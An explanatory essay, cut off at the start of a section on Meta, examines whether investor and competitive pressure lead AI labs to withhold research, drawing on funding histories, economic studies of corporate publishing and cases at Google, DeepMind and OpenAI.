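# Investment pressure and the withholding of technical research by AI companies

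## What AI companies publish and who pays for their research

AI companies now do much of the leading research on artificial intelligence, and they decide how much of it to publish. A frontier lab, meaning a company or institute that trains AI models near the best current level of ability, can describe a new training method in full, describe part of it, or use it in a product without publishing it. University researchers depend on that decision because they build on what the labs release. Rival companies build on it too, which gives a lab reason to hesitate before publishing.

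People now also argue about how money affects the decision to publish. Training a leading model takes an enormous amount of computing power, and whoever pays for it usually wants a return. Many people suspect that this is why the labs publish less about their best models than they once did. Judging whether they are right requires knowing what a company can disclose, what it can withhold, and who funds it.

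### What a company can release

An AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts gradually as it processes training data. For a chatbot, that data is mostly text. A company can write about the model or release parts of it.

| Form | What it is | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed paper | An article that independent researchers checked before a journal or conference accepted it | Judge the method, and repeat it if the authors give enough detail |
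| Preprint | An article that the authors post online without waiting for reviewers | Judge and repeat the method months sooner, without the reviewers' check |
| Technical report | The company's own account of how it built a model and how well the model performs, usually without peer review | Compare test scores, and copy whatever parts of the design the company describes |
| System card (or model card) | A document on a model's abilities, risks and safety tests | Judge the safety testing, but learn little about the training |
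| Blog post | An announcement, often with charts and examples | Learn that a result exists, and seldom how to get it |
| Open weights | The model's learned numbers, for anyone to download | Run, alter and study the model |
| Code | The programs that train or run a model | Follow the same procedure, given data and enough computers |
| Training data | The text, images or other material the model learned from | Check what went in, and with the code try to repeat the training |

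The names guarantee very little. One technical report may be as informative as a good paper and the next may be nearly empty.

People overrate open weights more often than anything else AI companies publish. Someone who downloads a model can run it privately, retrain it for a new task, or disable its safety features, but can't tell from the weights which texts the company chose, how it filtered them, or which experiments failed. Recreating the model would require the method, the code and the data, and companies almost never release all three. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), which presents a yearly scorecard of what AI companies disclose, reports that IBM was the only one of thirteen companies to give enough detail for outside researchers to replicate its training data. It describes three of the most influential companies that release weights (DeepSeek, Meta and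 Alibaba) as "quite opaque". The scorecard also covers matters such as energy use and risk policy, so a low score does not by itself show that a company hid its algorithms.

### Four ways to withhold

A company can withhold research in four ways, and there is a recent example of each:

- It can leave a finding unpublished. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, publishes its safety research but holds back findings about how to make models more capable, reported Albergotti (2024), in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That’s a problem for innovation*.
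- It can delay. Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, put a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, according to a Financial Times report that Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quoted.
- It can leave out the details that others need to repeat the work. Meta released its Llama 4 model without a technical report, as Stanford HAI noted.
- It can publish only favourable results. DeepMind blocked papers with comparisons that made Google's Gemini models look bad, according to researchers whose accounts to the Financial Times appear in ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*.

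Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as a "preview" in 2025 and released a six-page model card three weeks later. British lawmakers complained that the card was late and lacked detail, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). Their complaint concerned safety testing. A company can be slow to publish safety documents for reasons unrelated to protecting a method, so the episode is weaker evidence of commercial secrecy than it may look.

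Some withholding is also much easier to see than the rest. Any reader can notice that a report omits the size of the training data, but outsiders can't tell when a company has held back a paper or published only its flattering results. The public depends on employees to reveal this. The Financial Times drew on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Seven people can establish that a practice exists, but they can't say much about how many papers it stopped.

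A lab can publish hundreds of papers a year on robotics, weather forecasting, medical images and chatbot safety, yet withhold the method that makes its main product better than the competition. That method might be the mix of training data or the way the lab rewards a model for correct reasoning. Daniel Zhang, a policy manager at Stanford who helped to set up the scorecard, told Albergotti in 2024 that big technology companies still published a lot of AI papers, but that the papers were less likely to reveal how the most advanced models work. Anthropic's stated policy has the same effect by design, since the company could double its output of safety papers without publishing any capability methods.

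### Who pays

The labs get their money from quite different places, and 2026 changed the picture a good deal.

Alphabet, which owns Google and Google DeepMind, and Meta, which owns Facebook, pay for AI research mostly with earnings from their existing businesses, especially advertising, so their labs do not have to find investors. But both parents are public companies, and unhappy shareholders can sell. According to an account quoted by Slashdot, DeepMind became central to its parent company's effort to make money from AI at a time when investors worried that Google had lost its early lead to OpenAI.

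OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, started in 2015 as a non-profit and now runs on private capital as well as its own revenue. In March 2026 it announced $122 billion in commitments at a valuation of $852 billion (OpenAI, 2026). Amazon, the chip maker Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank anchored the round, Microsoft added to its earlier stake, and individuals put in over $3 billion through their banks. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that it would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it wanted to put safety first (Revell, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*). By the start of December OpenAI expected to list in the first half of 2027 and was looking for up to $20 billion more, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). It had wanted $30 billion in September, but investors showed less interest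 than it had hoped.

Anthropic also relied on private investors until 19 November 2026, when it listed on the Nasdaq exchange and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the company's share prospectus, put the money raised before the listing at $141 billion, of which the company still had $131 billion. It had also committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means it is legally obliged to balance its shareholders' interests against a stated mission, in this case the responsible development of advanced AI. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this could lead some investors to value the shares lower.

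The Chinese lab DeepSeek now has outside investors, so the usual description of it as self-funded is out of date. Liang Wenfeng launched it in 2023 with money from his own hedge fund, High-Flyer, according to Griessel (2026) in *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?*, and it took no outside money for about three years. That changed in June 2026, when it raised around 50 billion yuan at a valuation of about $59 billion, with some 20 billion yuan coming from Liang himself, according to Jiang (2026) in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*. A second round within months raised nearly $16 billion and brought in powerful state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. The second round's backers include the internet firm Tencent, the battery maker CATL and China Mobile, and together they hold 17.3%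 through a shared vehicle, according to company records cited in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. Tencent and CATL had also invested in the first round. By the second round, DeepSeek's valuation had reached about $92 billion.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) differs most from all of these. It is a non-profit in Seattle that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014. It relies on philanthropic money and grants, and has no shareholders who want its share price to rise.

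Investors who fund AI companies do not necessarily control them. The founders of Alphabet and Meta hold shares with extra votes. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's founders have a special class of share that will let them largely run the company as long as enough of them stay. Liang led DeepSeek's first outside funding round, which keeps him in control of the company's direction. Outside investors in these firms could hardly order a lab to withhold a paper. If they influence publication, it is probably because managers anticipate their reaction, which could lower the share price, make the next funding round harder, and reduce the value of employees' stock. If so, OpenAI has the most pressing reason to consider what investors think, because it is still seeking money and getting less than it asked for.

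### Investors and rivals

A company is under investment pressure when it acts a certain way because its funders expect a return, whether they are venture funds, a parent company or public shareholders. It is under competitive pressure when it acts a certain way because rivals could use what it reveals. People often confuse the two because either can lead a company to withhold the same paper, but sometimes only one is present.

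Before June 2026, DeepSeek had many competitors but no outside investors. If it withheld a method then, the reason could have been fear of competitors but not pressure from a venture fund. Liang's hedge fund, which financed DeepSeek, may have wanted a return, but Liang was both the financier and the founder. Similarly, a university group that withholds a result until its own paper is ready has competitors but no shareholders.

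When DeepMind blocks a paper showing that a rival's model beat Gemini on some test, investment pressure, or ordinary salesmanship, is a better explanation than fear of being copied. The rival would gain almost nothing from reading the result, since it can run the test itself, but customers and shareholders would take notice.

It is harder to tell whether investor pressure or competition led to Google's embargo. Its investors were worried because a competitor had pulled ahead, and they passed that worry on to management. Google might well have imposed the same delay even if its owners had no interest in profit, as long as it was still racing OpenAI. Anthropic's explanation raises a similar difficulty. The company gave competition as its reason for holding back capability findings, which is very likely sincere, but its investors would also welcome that reason.

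DeepSeek may soon offer a cleaner comparison, because it already had rivals when the investors arrived. According to one of Jiang's sources, Liang told prospective backers that the company's only interest was making its models more intelligent. By November, Yicai Global reported that attention had turned to whether DeepSeek could deliver commercial results to match the investment. It is unclear how long the new shareholders will be satisfied with Liang's goal.

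### From open research to ChatGPT

In the 2010s, Albergotti recalled, the large technology companies hired AI researchers away from universities with high pay and a promise that they could keep publishing. *Attention Is All You Need*, a 2017 paper by eight researchers, most of them at Google, is the best-known product of that bargain. It described the transformer, a design for language models that weighs how strongly each word in a passage bears on every other word. The transformer processes the words of a training text in parallel rather than one after another, which made it practical to train on vast amounts of text. Anyone could use the design, and OpenAI used it for its GPT models, where the T stands for "transformer". Economists call this a spillover, the benefit that others, including rivals, get from research they did not pay for.

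OpenAI had made an even broader promise in its 2015 founding announcement, which survives in the Future of Life Institute's *OpenAI announced*. It undertook to build "value for everyone rather than shareholders", strongly encourage its researchers to publish, and share any patents with the world. On an early mission page, OpenAI pledged not to keep information private "for private benefit", but said it expected to keep some technologies private in the long term because of safety concerns. OpenAI was therefore already giving a safety argument for secrecy when it presented itself as a non-profit with nothing to sell. It has since narrowed its patent promise. *Our approach to patents* (2025) pledges that OpenAI will use its patents only defensively, with a potentially broad exception for anyone who harms the company or its users.

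ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and showed that a language model could be a mass-market product. Four months later OpenAI published a report on GPT-4 that did not explain how it had built the model. Google shared little about the inner workings of Gemini. When Albergotti asked the head of one major AI company whether it planned to publish its discoveries, the executive looked at him as if he were crazy. A DeepMind researcher quoted by Slashdot could not imagine the lab releasing the transformer work now. Commercial rivals, very large investments and more capable models with more potential for misuse all arrived in the same few years, so the timing fits several explanations for this secrecy equally well.

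Those who blame investors for the secrecy argue that investors are paying for a technical lead, which is not worth the price if anyone can copy it from a paper. Others answer that companies still benefit from publishing papers, code and weights, because these attract recruits and customers and let outsiders contribute free improvements. Still others accept that the labs have become more secretive but attribute this to other causes, such as fear of misuse, theft by foreign states, legal risk, or rivalry that would exist whoever owned the companies.

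## The argument that investment pressure reduces publication

People who blame investors for AI companies' secrecy usually argue that investors pay for a technical lead, and that publishing a method shortens this lead by helping other companies catch up. In their account, managers tighten the rules for publishing research because they know investors will judge them by what the company is worth.

The argument can apply even where founders control the company, because they still want the next funding round to go well. But each step depends on an assumption, and some of these assumptions are more plausible than others.

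### What each step assumes

Investors may well value a lead, but this gives a company a reason to withhold research only if the lead consists of methods. A company can also be ahead because it has more chips or more customers, and publishing a paper gives away neither. Investors disagree about what gives an AI company a lasting advantage, or moat. Some are certainly being asked to bet largely on methods. In Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's share prospectus, the core of the business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company warns that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

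Publication shortens a lead only if rivals can use what they read and would not soon have worked it out for themselves. If two labs run nearly the same experiments in the same month, neither gains much by hiding the results from the other.

Managers who fear that publishing research will lower the company's valuation must believe that investors will eventually notice the damage. Investors can see revenue and test scores, but they can't see competitors learning a method from a paper. The harm may only show up a year later, when a competitor releases a better model for reasons that nobody outside can trace. This step therefore assumes that managers look further ahead than investors do, or at least expect the share price to reflect the harm eventually.

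Finally, the argument holds only if stricter review helps the company more than it hurts it. Many researchers want to publish and can easily find another job. If stricter review drove away the people who would have found the next method, even a manager who cared only about valuation would relax it.

### What happened when rivals used corporate science

The best evidence that copying discourages companies from publishing comes from outside AI. In *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research*, Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021) studied about 800,000 scientific articles that American companies published between 1980 and 2015, and used patent citations to work out who had benefited from them. When a company's patent cited one of its own articles, they took this as a sign that the company had used its own science. When another company's patent cited the article, they counted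 a spillover. They gave spillovers more weight the more the two companies' sales overlapped, so a citation from a direct competitor counted for much more than one from a company in a different business.

Patent citations are a rough measure of use, but in a 1994 survey of industrial lab directors, companies whose patents cited other firms' articles did tend to report that other firms' research had helped them.

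In the study's 2020 manuscript, which covers 3,807 manufacturers, the economists compared each company with itself over time and controlled for its spending on research and development. When rivals cited a company 1% more, it tended to publish 0.076% fewer articles two years later. When the company cited its own work 1% more, it tended to publish 0.069% more. If the relationship holds for larger changes, a company whose rivals cite it twice as often will publish roughly 5% less.

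That figure is probably too low. When a field becomes promising, everyone in it publishes and patents more, so a company's output and its rivals' citations rise together, which hides some of the harm. To avoid this, Arora, Belenzon and Sheer used research tax credits, which differ between US states. A tax credit leads a rival to patent more without making the company's own field more promising. The estimated effect then nearly doubled, to 0.146% fewer articles for each 1% rise in rivals' citations, or about 10% fewer when the citations double.

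Share prices followed the same pattern. Companies were worth more, relative to their assets, when their own patents cited their research, and worth less when their rivals' patents did. About 0.63 extra citations from a company's own patents made up for one from a rival's patents.

Once a company publishes useful research, it is also hard to stop other companies from using it. Articles cited by the company's own patents received an average of 1.1 citations from other companies' patents, compared with 0.1 for its other articles. Not all of this use harms the company. Among companies with at least one cited article, outside citations averaged 8.6 a year, but only 3.1 after weighting for competition.

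In 1990, a company's patents were about as likely to cite its own research as a rival's, but by 2015 they were twice as likely to cite a rival's, according to the American Economic Association's *The risk of research* (2021). Over the same period, the number of articles the companies published fell by about 60% relative to their sales. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer estimated that changes in who used the research could explain up to 40% of the fall in publications.

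That estimate looks too high. It appears to come from multiplying the growth in rivals' citations, about 350%, by 0.146, which gives a drop of about 51%. This shortcut works only for small changes. Compounding the same figures gives a drop of about 20% from rivals' citations and a gain of about 8% from companies' own use, for a net fall of roughly 13%. Rivals would still matter, but the net effect would account for closer to a fifth of the decline, leaving most of it to other causes.

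Arora, Belenzon and Sheer do not claim to have proved cause and effect, and their results fit AI companies imperfectly. They studied a sample of manufacturers, which would normally leave out software companies. More importantly, they counted articles, and a company can publish fewer articles either because it does less research or because it withholds its findings. In their theoretical model, research always leaks to rivals, and a company can limit the leakage only by doing less research. AI companies, by contrast, spend more on research than ever and can stop some of the leakage by not publishing. The study supports the claim that companies dislike helping their rivals, but it can't show how much finished work they withhold for that reason.

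### The decline of company science

A related study, *The decline of science in corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2018), offers possible evidence that investors played a part. It covers about 450,000 articles by listed American companies from 1980 to 2006. Companies that were already publishing in the early 1980s cut their output by about 25% per decade. Over the same years, the stock market came to value their science less. Each article these companies had accumulated was associated with roughly $900,000 of market value in the 1980s, but only about $295,000 by the end of the 1990s. The value of patents did not fall. Acquirers also stopped paying extra for companies with a record of scientific publication, though they still paid for patents.

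The three economists concluded that companies had been "following market signals" when they withdrew from science. This is about the closest anyone comes in the older literature to saying that investors caused a fall in publication.

But they doubted that secrecy was the main reason. The fall in publication was concentrated in the most influential journals, which mainly carry basic research. If companies had merely become more secretive, the missing articles should have been mostly applied ones, with commercial details worth hiding. Companies buying other firms should also have kept paying for their scientific ability, even if they planned to keep the results to themselves. And national statistics showed companies shifting their budgets from research to development. Old industrial labs such as Bell Labs and Xerox PARC mostly did less science, which is a different problem from doing the science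 and withholding the results.

The causes of the decline remain unsettled. *Killing the Golden Goose?* (2015), an earlier version of the work, linked it to globalization and to companies' narrower range of businesses. The published article mentions these and impatient investors as possible causes but tests none of them. *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2023) added another possible cause, which is that inventions from universities can replace a company's own and so reduce its need for research.

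### Why AI may be an extreme case

Even if rivals explain only part of the older decline, they could matter much more in AI, partly because patents protect AI methods poorly. American courts do not accept patents on abstract ideas or mathematical formulas as such, and a method for training a model can closely resemble both. Companies obtain AI patents anyway, but these are hard to enforce because training happens inside a competitor's data centre, where the patent owner can't see which methods the competitor uses. A patent also has to describe the method publicly.

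This leaves trade secrecy, which *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes as perhaps the only reasonable way to protect source code. The law stops protecting a trade secret once it is generally known or other people can easily work it out. So a company that publishes a training method informs its rivals and also gives up its legal claim against an engineer who takes the method to a new employer. Even the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which describes low transparency as an obstacle to independent research, acknowledges that companies sometimes need to limit disclosure to protect such secrets.

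Companies use this reasoning themselves. Amazon, for example, cited trade secrets and the risk of reverse engineering when it declined to disclose the computing power and design behind its models, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the study behind Stanford's scorecard.

The drug industry, where patents are unusually strong, offers a rough comparison. In the data that Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi collected, drug companies published more articles over time, while companies in most other industries published fewer. This fits the idea that companies publish more freely when the law protects their inventions, but the evidence is only suggestive. Energy companies also published more, which patents don't obviously explain, and even drug companies placed fewer articles in the leading journals.

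Competitors can also copy published ideas quickly. Xerox took until 1950 to bring to market a photocopying process invented in 1937, and for years hardly anyone else worked on it. When IBM researchers announced a new kind of superconductor in 1987, other groups made important further discoveries within weeks. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer used this contrast, which they took from a former Bell Labs researcher, to show that ideas had come to spread much faster. AI is probably closer to the superconductor case. A competitor that reads about a better training method already has the computers and programmers to use it, and can test it on a small model before committing to a large one.

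The more training costs, the more money competitors can save by using a published method. Suppose that a training run costs $1 billion and a new method cuts that cost by a tenth. If the method is published, every competitor that uses it can save $100 million on a run of the same size. A paper that reports failed experiments could be worth nearly as much, because competitors can avoid repeating them.

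Researchers also move between the labs, which supports the argument less than people tend to assume. They take ideas with them, so a company has reason to guard whatever it still can. But rivals may also soon learn a method whether or not the company publishes it, in which case secrecy gains the company very little.

### If AI speeds up research

A method that makes AI better at research could be worth more than these examples suggest. A lab can use such a method to find the next one sooner, and then use both to find a third. A lead that competitors would once have closed in six months might then grow. Publishing the method would let competitors improve at the same speed.

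Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including current and former employees of the leading labs and university researchers. They asked what the researchers expected companies to do with models capable of AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten thought the labs would keep such models for their own use, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or the government.

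The most common reason for expecting secrecy, given in 12 interviews, was that releasing a model would help competitors. In ten interviews, researchers said computing power is limited, so a lab that serves customers has less left for research. One suggested that $100,000 of computing might do the work of researchers paid $1 million. In six interviews, interviewees mentioned security or the risk that others would copy the model's abilities.

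Interviewees mentioned investors mainly as a reason for companies to release models. In ten interviews, researchers expected financial pressure to push companies towards release, because the companies need revenue and new funding. A startup founder said that the labs had to raise another $20 billion every year and therefore had to show investors growing sales. "Holding a model back is expensive," he said. An investor can want a company to sell access to a model and also to hide how it built the model, so these interviews are consistent with the argument that investment pressure reduces publication. But they show that pressure for returns has no single effect on openness.

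The interviews are weak evidence of how companies will behave. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, but only 25 took part, and they discussed models rather than papers. The interviews are also more than a year old. They are useful mainly because many of the interviewees worked inside the labs and found the competitive motive obvious.

### Why a company might delay a paper

An invented example shows how a manager might decide about a single paper. Let B be the benefit to the company of publishing it, for instance in reputation and new recruits. Let L be the profit that the company would lose if rivals copied the method, and let p be the chance that the rivals would not soon have found it anyway. Then:

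Net gain from publishing = B − pL

L is multiplied by p because a company loses nothing by revealing what its rivals were about to discover. If B is $20 million and L is $100 million, publishing costs the company a net $30 million when p is 0.5 and gains it $10 million when p is 0.1. The company breaks even when p is 0.2, which is B divided by L.

As time passes, rivals run more experiments and hire more of the company's staff, so p falls. Suppose that it drops from 0.5 to 0.1 in six months. The manager then has these options:

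| Choice | Value of p on publication | Net gain |
|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 0.5 | −$30 million |
| Publish in six months | 0.1 | +$10 million |
| Never publish | Does not apply | $0 |

A company does better to delay publication than to publish immediately or keep the research secret permanently. The six-month embargo reported at Google DeepMind is consistent with this, since a company that saw no benefit in publishing would have no reason to set an end date.

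The benefit may also shrink during the delay, because older results impress people less. If B drops to $15 million, the company still gains $5 million by publishing after six months. If B drops below $10 million, it does better to withhold the paper. The worst outcome for the researchers is that a rival publishes first, which removes most of the credit they hoped for. A company with an embargo therefore has to guess how close its rivals are to publishing the same result, and it will sometimes be wrong.

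If a method gave its owner a growing advantage, L would rise each month with the head start, and p might hardly fall if rivals were dropping further behind. Delay would then not make the paper any safer to publish, so the company would probably withhold it permanently.

### Where investors come in

B − pL has no term for ownership, so investors can affect whether the company publishes only by changing B, p or L.

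Investment pressure could reduce publication by making the company more afraid of losing its lead. Suppose a rival's success would also make the company's next funding round harder, raising L from $100 million to $250 million. The company now breaks even at a p of 0.08. A paper with a p of 0.1, which was worth publishing before, would now cost it a net $5 million.

Impatience could have a similar effect. Hiring good researchers pays off over years, so a manager who has to raise money this winter might count only half of the $20 million benefit. A paper with a p of 0.15 would then go from a gain of $5 million to a loss of $5 million. Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi cite an estimate that only about a tenth of institutional investors care about a company's long-term performance and know enough to judge it. By 2010 the average holding period for shares on American exchanges was about four months.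 But impatience can make the harm from publishing look as distant as the benefit, because a shareholder who plans to sell in four months has little reason to fear a rival's model that is a year away. Investors can also raise B, because companies sometimes publish to show investors how good their research is.

Investment pressure could plausibly reduce publication, but the economic research mostly supports the part of the argument about rivals. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer examined share prices and found that investors valued companies less when their science helped competitors. Those investors may have been predicting lower profits, which the managers could predict too. Every company in the sample was publicly traded, so the study can't compare companies under strong investment pressure with companies under little or none.

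Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi made such a comparison, though only in a footnote, using about 3,600 listed and private European companies that published research between 1997 and 2007. After allowing for sales, both groups cut their publications at about the same rate. If stock market pressure had been the main cause, the listed companies should have cut theirs faster. The result counts against the idea that public shareholders are especially to blame, but it doesn't rule out pressure from investors in general, because private companies also have owners who want a return.

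The nearest test for AI uses model releases rather than papers. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, examined how financial markets moved around 47 releases between late 2022 and 2025, 23 of them open-weight and 24 closed. Long-term US government bond yields typically fell by about a tenth of a percentage point around closed releases and rose by about the same amount around open ones. There was weak evidence that shares in American technology companies closely tied to AI did worse around open releases, roughly as the argument predicts, but the results were too noisy for him to say so with any confidence. The bond results are clearer, but bond yields reflect what investors expect of the whole economy, so they don't show whether investors would pay more for a company that keeps its methods secret.

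## What companies have said and done to restrict publication

Companies seldom announce that they have stopped publishing something. A few have explained their decisions in a document or in remarks to staff, and journalists have learned of other restrictions from employees. A manager worried about the share price would probably not say so in a memo about papers, so investor pressure may have played a part even when a company does not mention it.

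### Google's "sensitive topics" review

In 2020, before ChatGPT was released, Google added a round of review for papers on subjects it considered sensitive, Dave and Dastin reported for Reuters that December. The case is one of the best documented, though it has little to do with trade secrets. Dave and Dastin drew on internal webpages, correspondence and interviews, and three employees told them the policy began in June.

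Google asked researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing any of dozens of topics, such as face analysis or the sorting of people by race, gender or politics. The list also included China, the oil industry, COVID-19, self-driving vehicles and bias in Google's own services. Google said on an internal page that even seemingly inoffensive projects increasingly raised "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues". At the time, governments were proposing rules for AI, and some officials cited research on the flaws of facial analysis software.

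In at least three cases, Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. A senior manager told researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone" in a paper on recommendation systems, which choose what people see on services such as YouTube. The draft raised concerns that these systems could spread disinformation and produce unfair results. The published version instead said they could promote accurate information and fairness, and the authors had removed every reference to Google's products.

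Another team had found that a language model could reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from its training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. Its members exchanged more than 100 emails with reviewers and removed a discussion of how this might break copyright or European privacy law. Google then published the paper, which still included the technical finding.

Google declined to comment to Reuters. In a statement that month, Jeff Dean, a senior vice president, said Google supported research on AI ethics and was working on its review process because too many checks could become cumbersome. He was responding to the departure of Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team. She said Google fired her after she questioned an order not to publish a paper on the harms of language models, while Google said she resigned. Reuters could not establish whether that paper went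 through the new review. Margaret Mitchell, the team's other co-lead, spoke on the record of "a serious problem of censorship".

None of these people mentioned investors. Bad publicity can hurt a share price, but Google would have feared regulators and lawsuits even without outside shareholders. Eight current and former employees told Reuters that Google's standard review already checked papers for trade secrets. Google still published very freely at the time, so the existence of such a review is weak evidence of how much a company withholds.

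### OpenAI leaves the method out of its GPT-4 report

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report*, published in March 2023, does not disclose the model's size or design, the hardware or computing power used, how the training data was constructed, or the training method. The report attributes these omissions to "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

The "GPT-4 Technical Report" disclosed some basic details about the model that would not have helped a competent rival much. It states that GPT-4 is a transformer trained to predict the next piece of text, that the training data was partly public and partly licensed, and that people's ratings of its answers guided a later stage of training.

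The report's section on predicting a model's performance shows how a company can announce a technical achievement without giving it away. OpenAI used this formula:

L(C) = aC^b + c

L is the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, and C is the computing power used to train it. OpenAI found the constants a, b and c by fitting the formula to smaller models. The constant c is the loss that would remain however much computing power OpenAI used. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss very accurately from training runs that used as little as a ten-thousandth of its computing power.

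The GPT-4 Technical Report describes how OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance from smaller training runs. A lab that can make such predictions can test a design at low cost before paying for the full training run. But the report omits the constants in the prediction formula, and its chart shows computing power only as a fraction of GPT-4's. Readers can see that a small run used a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power but can't find out how much GPT-4 used.

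OpenAI was mainly protecting its method, and it was more open about weak results than Google's reviewers, who had been protecting the company's image in 2020. It reported that GPT-4 scored 80.9 on DROP, a reading test, against 88.4 for the best specialised system, and that the model ranked below the 5th percentile in the Codeforces programming contests.

OpenAI's two reasons, competition and safety, are hard to separate. Hiding the number of chips does little to stop someone from misusing GPT-4. It might slow other developers who want to build something as powerful, which OpenAI could regard as a safety benefit, but those developers are also its competitors. OpenAI planned to share further details with outside advisers, who would help it weigh both concerns against the scientific value of openness. OpenAI did not mention investors in its explanation, although Microsoft had announced a multibillion-dollar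 investment in the company two months earlier.

### Google puts products before papers

In response to ChatGPT, Google decided to keep findings in-house until its products were on the market. IESE Insight's *Why firms pursue scientific publications, and when they avoid them* reports that in 2023 Dean, by then head of AI, told staff that OpenAI had kept up with Google's work by reading its papers and had used some of Google's discoveries to make ChatGPT.

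Dean's rule was a delay, and Google went on publishing, so the same article goes too far in describing Google as no longer sharing its findings with the world. But the delay depended on a product, so a finding that Google never built into one could stay secret indefinitely, as could a useful failed experiment.

The rule also protects a method only until the paper comes out after the product's release. Rivals can then copy the method as easily as before. The rule makes most sense for a company that wants to reach customers first, perhaps because a competitor has just done so using that company's idea.

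Dean was senior enough to set the policy, and his explanation is unusually specific. He said Google became more careful about publishing after a rival profited from its published research, which is among the clearest statements of competitive pressure anyone has made. However, IESE Insight reports his remarks to staff second-hand and includes no response from Google. Dean did not mention shareholders in that account.

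The practice had spread by early 2024, when Albergotti reported that leading AI companies were asking employees to keep their accomplishments secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing papers altogether. Meanwhile, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was urging American lawmakers to fund public computing power. He warned that otherwise a very narrow set of actors would end up with "a bunch of insights that are hard to publish". Anthropic was already contributing to this problem for science by holding back its own capability findings.

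Albergotti attributed this to the industry entering a commercial phase in which years of research had to start producing profit. That resembles the argument about investors, but it was his interpretation and not something a company had told him.

### Google DeepMind's rules of 2025

In early April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The newspaper's seven sources described a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers, stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. ITdaily describes the embargo as lasting up to six months, which would let managers release some papers sooner.

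DeepMind blocked some papers entirely, including those with sensitive information about Gemini and the unflattering comparisons. It also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. That is surprising, because a paper about a rival's flaws would make DeepMind look good to customers and shareholders. According to ITdaily, DeepMind did not want to appear "hostile". Managers may have expected OpenAI to respond with a paper about Gemini.

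The researchers said the rules were meant to protect the company's competitive edge, The Next Web reported. ITdaily traces the change to 2023, when Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and began to prioritize product development. Dean gave his instruction the same year, so the 2025 rules look like a stricter version of a policy Google already had, although no source directly connects the two.

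After the merger, teams working on commercial Gemini products also had better access to resources than research teams. This can reduce publication, because an experiment that never gets computing time produces nothing to publish. It is not strictly withholding, since the company has no finished result to hide, and it would not appear in a list of blocked papers.

DeepMind replied that it still shared a lot of research with academics, but it acknowledged that its policy had changed. Most of the other evidence comes from a single Financial Times article, which ITdaily, The Next Web and Sherwood News retold without independent confirmation. DeepMind's reply, as ITdaily reports it, does not confirm the length of the embargo or the reasons for blocking particular papers. It is safe to conclude that DeepMind tightened its rules. The embargo is very likely real, given the number of sources, but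 the accounts of individual papers may rest on one or two people.

The sources were not neutral, since one told the newspaper that being unable to publish is "a career killer for a researcher" and some had quit over the issue. But hardly anyone else could have known about the rules, and a scientist who resented them had little reason to invent a six-month limit when a total ban would have sounded worse.

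The embargo applied to strategic papers about generative AI, the technology behind Gemini. Google could still give away tools for biologists, which do not help OpenAI build a better chatbot. Some critics claimed more than the evidence supported. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs Iris.ai, a Norwegian company that builds AI for scientific research, told The Next Web that she could hardly imagine DeepMind releasing something like AlphaFold so readily under the new rules. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and more than two million researchers have used its second version.

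Investors appear in the Financial Times story only as background. Their worry that Google had lost its lead may explain why its managers felt under pressure, but it does not show that anyone blocked a paper to benefit shareholders.

The rules were still controversial more than a year later. In August 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that researchers at the data firm Zeki had suggested the rules made DeepMind less attractive to scientists. That month Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, stepped aside after a wave of complaints from employees, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). It is unclear whether the new leadership will keep the rules.

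Dean was leaving Google too. He told the New York Times that "we might make decisions" that were not in a company's "purist financial interests". Axios interpreted this to mean that leaving a public company gave him more freedom to pursue scientific discoveries. His remark is the most direct suggestion by a senior person in these cases that owners' interests constrain a company's research. But he was talking about which problems to work on, and a person starting something new has a reason to praise the freedom it offers.

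### Meta becomes more selective

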